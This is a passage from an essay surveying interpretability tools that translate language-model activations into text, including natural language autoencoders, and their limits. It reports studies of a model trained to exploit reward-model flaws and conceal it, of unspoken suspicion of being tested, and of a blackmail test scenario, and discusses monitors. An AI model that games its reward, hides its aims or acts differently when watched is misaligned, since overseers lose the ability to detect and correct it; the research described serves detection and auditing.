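A language of thought needs subjects, predicates and a way to combine them into sentences, and shared concepts don't provide these. "Cats chase dogs" and "les chiens chassent les chats" (dogs chase cats) involve the same three concepts. If the shared features stand only for cats, dogs and chasing, this mismatched pair will overlap as much as a correct translation. A higher overlap for the correct translation would suggest that the model also shares information about who is chasing whom. The test would also need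 passive sentences, because in active sentences the chaser comes first in both languages, and the extra overlap might only reflect word order.

The phrase "the opposite of small" has more structure, because *opposite* applies to *small*. But the model could get from these two concepts to *large* without representing which applies to which, because they fit together in only one way.

A related experiment, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), has the same limitation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate concept, but a chain of associations from Dallas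 to Texas to Austin could produce the same result.

The shared features may not be neutral between languages. If a model converted every language into something close to English and worked with that, its features for French and Chinese would still overlap heavily. Anthropic's result does suggest that some of the model's concepts are not tied to the words of one language, but this doesn't make them sentence-like or digital.

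### Training a model to describe activations

The simplest tools for reading concepts list separate words. One is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*. It uses the effects of small changes at a middle layer on later processing, averaged over many positions in many texts, to build a single linear map for each layer. A list such as *cats, dogs, chase* can't add grammar that wasn't in the activation, but it also leaves out any grammar that was there.

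Other tools use a second language model as a translator. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and a way to train a translator for it. The training data pair activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know. In one example, a user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The translator receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

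In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained translators on a wider range of tasks and tested them on tasks very different from those in training. An activation oracle is usually a lightly modified copy of the model it reads. Its prompt includes activations and a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

These methods need examples with known answers, but researchers rarely know what a model's activations represent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such examples by training two models together to translate activations into text and back.

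1. The researchers take an activation from one layer of the target model, typically about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short passages describing the activation.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation.
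4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

Steps 3 and 4 do not require the descriptions to be readable English. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from the style of these summaries. The descriptions get their form, and perhaps some of their talk of thinking, from the summaries.

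The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

For example, suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, each squared error is 0.08, so the score is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0. Natural language autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, while training on the summaries alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4.

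### What the descriptions have revealed

The descriptions also became more informative during training, though some of the gains were small. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a text classification test.

Some of the better evidence comes from cases the researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

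Researchers can also steer the model by editing a description. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrots* to *cheese*. They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with a word like "mouse" or "house". In a stricter test, they replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did change Claude 3.5 Haiku's when done at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

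The main use so far is to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express, such as the suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never voiced such a suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

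This low rate is reassuring because the counting rule magnifies errors. If one description in a hundred mentioned an evaluation by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. They don't treat the measure as an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

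### Sentences from a code without sentences

A translator trained to write English will do so whether the activation contains a tensor product, a map of an Othello board or a position on a curve, just as a person can describe a picture of a red dog in words. Fluent output is therefore not evidence that the activation is language-like.

A high reconstruction score doesn't show that a network has a language of thought either. In the network with a separate entry for each of a hundred sentences, a verbaliser could learn to write "Ann is tall" whenever entry 47 is on, and a reconstructor could learn to switch on entry 47 whenever it reads "Ann is tall". The score would be a perfect 1, even though no part of the activation would stand for Ann and only the verbaliser's text would contain a subject and a predicate.

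Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbaliser's wording contains a private code. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the passages' ordinary meaning. This result is useful for understanding the descriptions, but it doesn't show how the original activation is organised. The researchers say their tool gives no insight into the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses.

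The tool might still help researchers test for structure. After a model has read "cats chase dogs", they could change the description to "dogs chase cats", steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructed activations, and ask it which animal is running away. The edits to the couplet replaced words but did not swap their roles. If swaps worked for many nouns and verbs, they would show that the model can use information about roles. But the reconstructor might have memorised a separate vector for each sentence, so researchers would also have to test combinations missing from its training.

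### Reading the activation or guessing

A translator is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it receives activations from a text about the United States and correctly outputs that the currency is the dollar, it may have decoded *dollar* from the activations, or decoded only *United States* and inferred the currency.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two kinds of translator with a model that saw only the text and the question. One translator was trained with the LatentQA method, and the other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that hasn't been trained to translate activations. On six sets of questions like the one about currency, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with LatentQA training, 38% with Patchscopes and 64% from the text alone. For Ministral 8B, the figures were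 61%, 27% and 68%. Such questions therefore can't show that a translator has learned anything from the activations beyond what the input text said.

Li and colleagues then trained models on biographies of fictional people. The translators had not seen the biographies, so they could answer reliably only by finding the facts in the activations. In the first set of biographies, people's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with their names. The second set shuffled the attributes, and the third used invented names and attributes. The table shows, for Llama, how often each method gave the right country of origin.

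| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both translators also scored 0% on the other five attributes of the invented people, such as their favourite food. The 72% in the first row mostly measures how well a translator can guess from names.

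In a more worrying reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the translator but not to the model it was reading. The translator should have answered that the activations contained no such facts. Instead, the translator with LatentQA training gave the invented answers from its own training 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

The zeros are harder to interpret, because the facts might not have been easy to find in those activations. In a later version of the experiment with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, a linear probe trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The translators might do better on activations where a probe works well. The reverse experiment doesn't depend on how easy the facts were to find, because they were certainly absent there.

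Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on their evaluations, and use them mainly to compare stages of training. They also argue that a description produced without a question is better evidence than an answer to one. If they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, the question would have suggested the answer. Rewording the questions changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. A verbaliser also receives only a single activation, which they think leaves it less able to draw further inferences, though they admit it could still describe something that isn't there.

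Their most impressive result shows how hard it is to separate what is read from the activations from what is already known. They tested auditing agents on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. With a natural language autoencoder, the agents could discover the cause of the behavior without seeing any of the training data, though *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the success rate at only 12–15%.

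The autoencoder's training data did not mention the study, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model. The verbaliser may therefore have recognised the chocolate in a recipe and supplied the rest from what it had already learned from the documents. This matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains, but hardly to an auditor, because either way the knowledge comes from the model under investigation.

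### Identifying a state without describing it

The verbaliser also invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims reliably.

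Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the scoring. A description can score well by identifying an activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Their example is a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A verbaliser might add that the model is deciding to soften bad news, or that it is estimating the reader's social class. If the reconstructor needs only the two words, both versions get the same score, though at most one is true. If the added claim does change the reconstruction, it raises the score whenever it moves the vector in the right direction, whether or not the claim is true.

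They apply this to evaluation awareness. The experiments show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but the difference could be the artificial style of the test prompts rather than a belief about being tested. The steering experiments are better evidence for the descriptions, because the model's behaviour could have contradicted them. But as Šekrst and Geld say, a change in behaviour shows that a state has an effect, not that it is a belief.

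In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, but in different models. Chen proposes training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description, because two descriptions can fit different activations and still give the same best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three times out of four and otherwise −2 or 2 equally often. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual score can't distinguish them. Chen's method kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported details.

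*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether the descriptions reveal that a hint has misled a model, or that the model has made something up without saying so. Mossing was one of the method's original developers. Using activations from several layers and positions, together with other changes, improved the results and reduced false claims. However, long training sometimes made the tool worse at auditing, so improving reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the tool will audit better.

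Another approach is to write example texts that anyone can test by running them through the original model. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Feng's tool, built for Qwen3.6-27B, found texts that activated 89% of the features in a test set. It also matched unfamiliar activations better than searching a large collection of texts or using a natural language autoencoder. Testing the texts shows whether they activate the direction, but people still have to decide what the texts have in common, and that can go wrong in the same way as labelling a probe.

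### Monitoring at the end of 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

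One reason for the change is that newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more important to monitor activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translation tools in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

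Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of compute. They write about 500 tokens for each activation they describe, so applying them to every token of a long transcript is impractical. Describing only a sample of the activations can miss relevant information. In a test where a model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, suspicion of being tested appeared less often in the 50 sampled descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning.

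These practical problems don't depend on the format of the activations. A nurse who reads a mercury thermometer can write "the patient has a fever", and the note is useful if it is correct, even though a column of mercury has no subject or predicate. Similarly, a monitor needs descriptions that change reliably with whatever it is meant to detect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that any monitor that reads text can read a translator's output, so developers can judge the two together by how many real problems they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

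Some warnings depend on who is doing what to whom. "The user is trying to deceive the model" and "the model is trying to deceive the user" contain the same concepts but require different responses. Developers could test a monitor on pairs of conversations that differ only in these roles. If it passed, the activations would have to encode the roles somehow, whether as a TPR, a set of matching tags or something nobody has thought of. The developers would also need to know whether the model intends the deception or is only representing it, a problem that Chalmers's propositional interpretability is meant to address.
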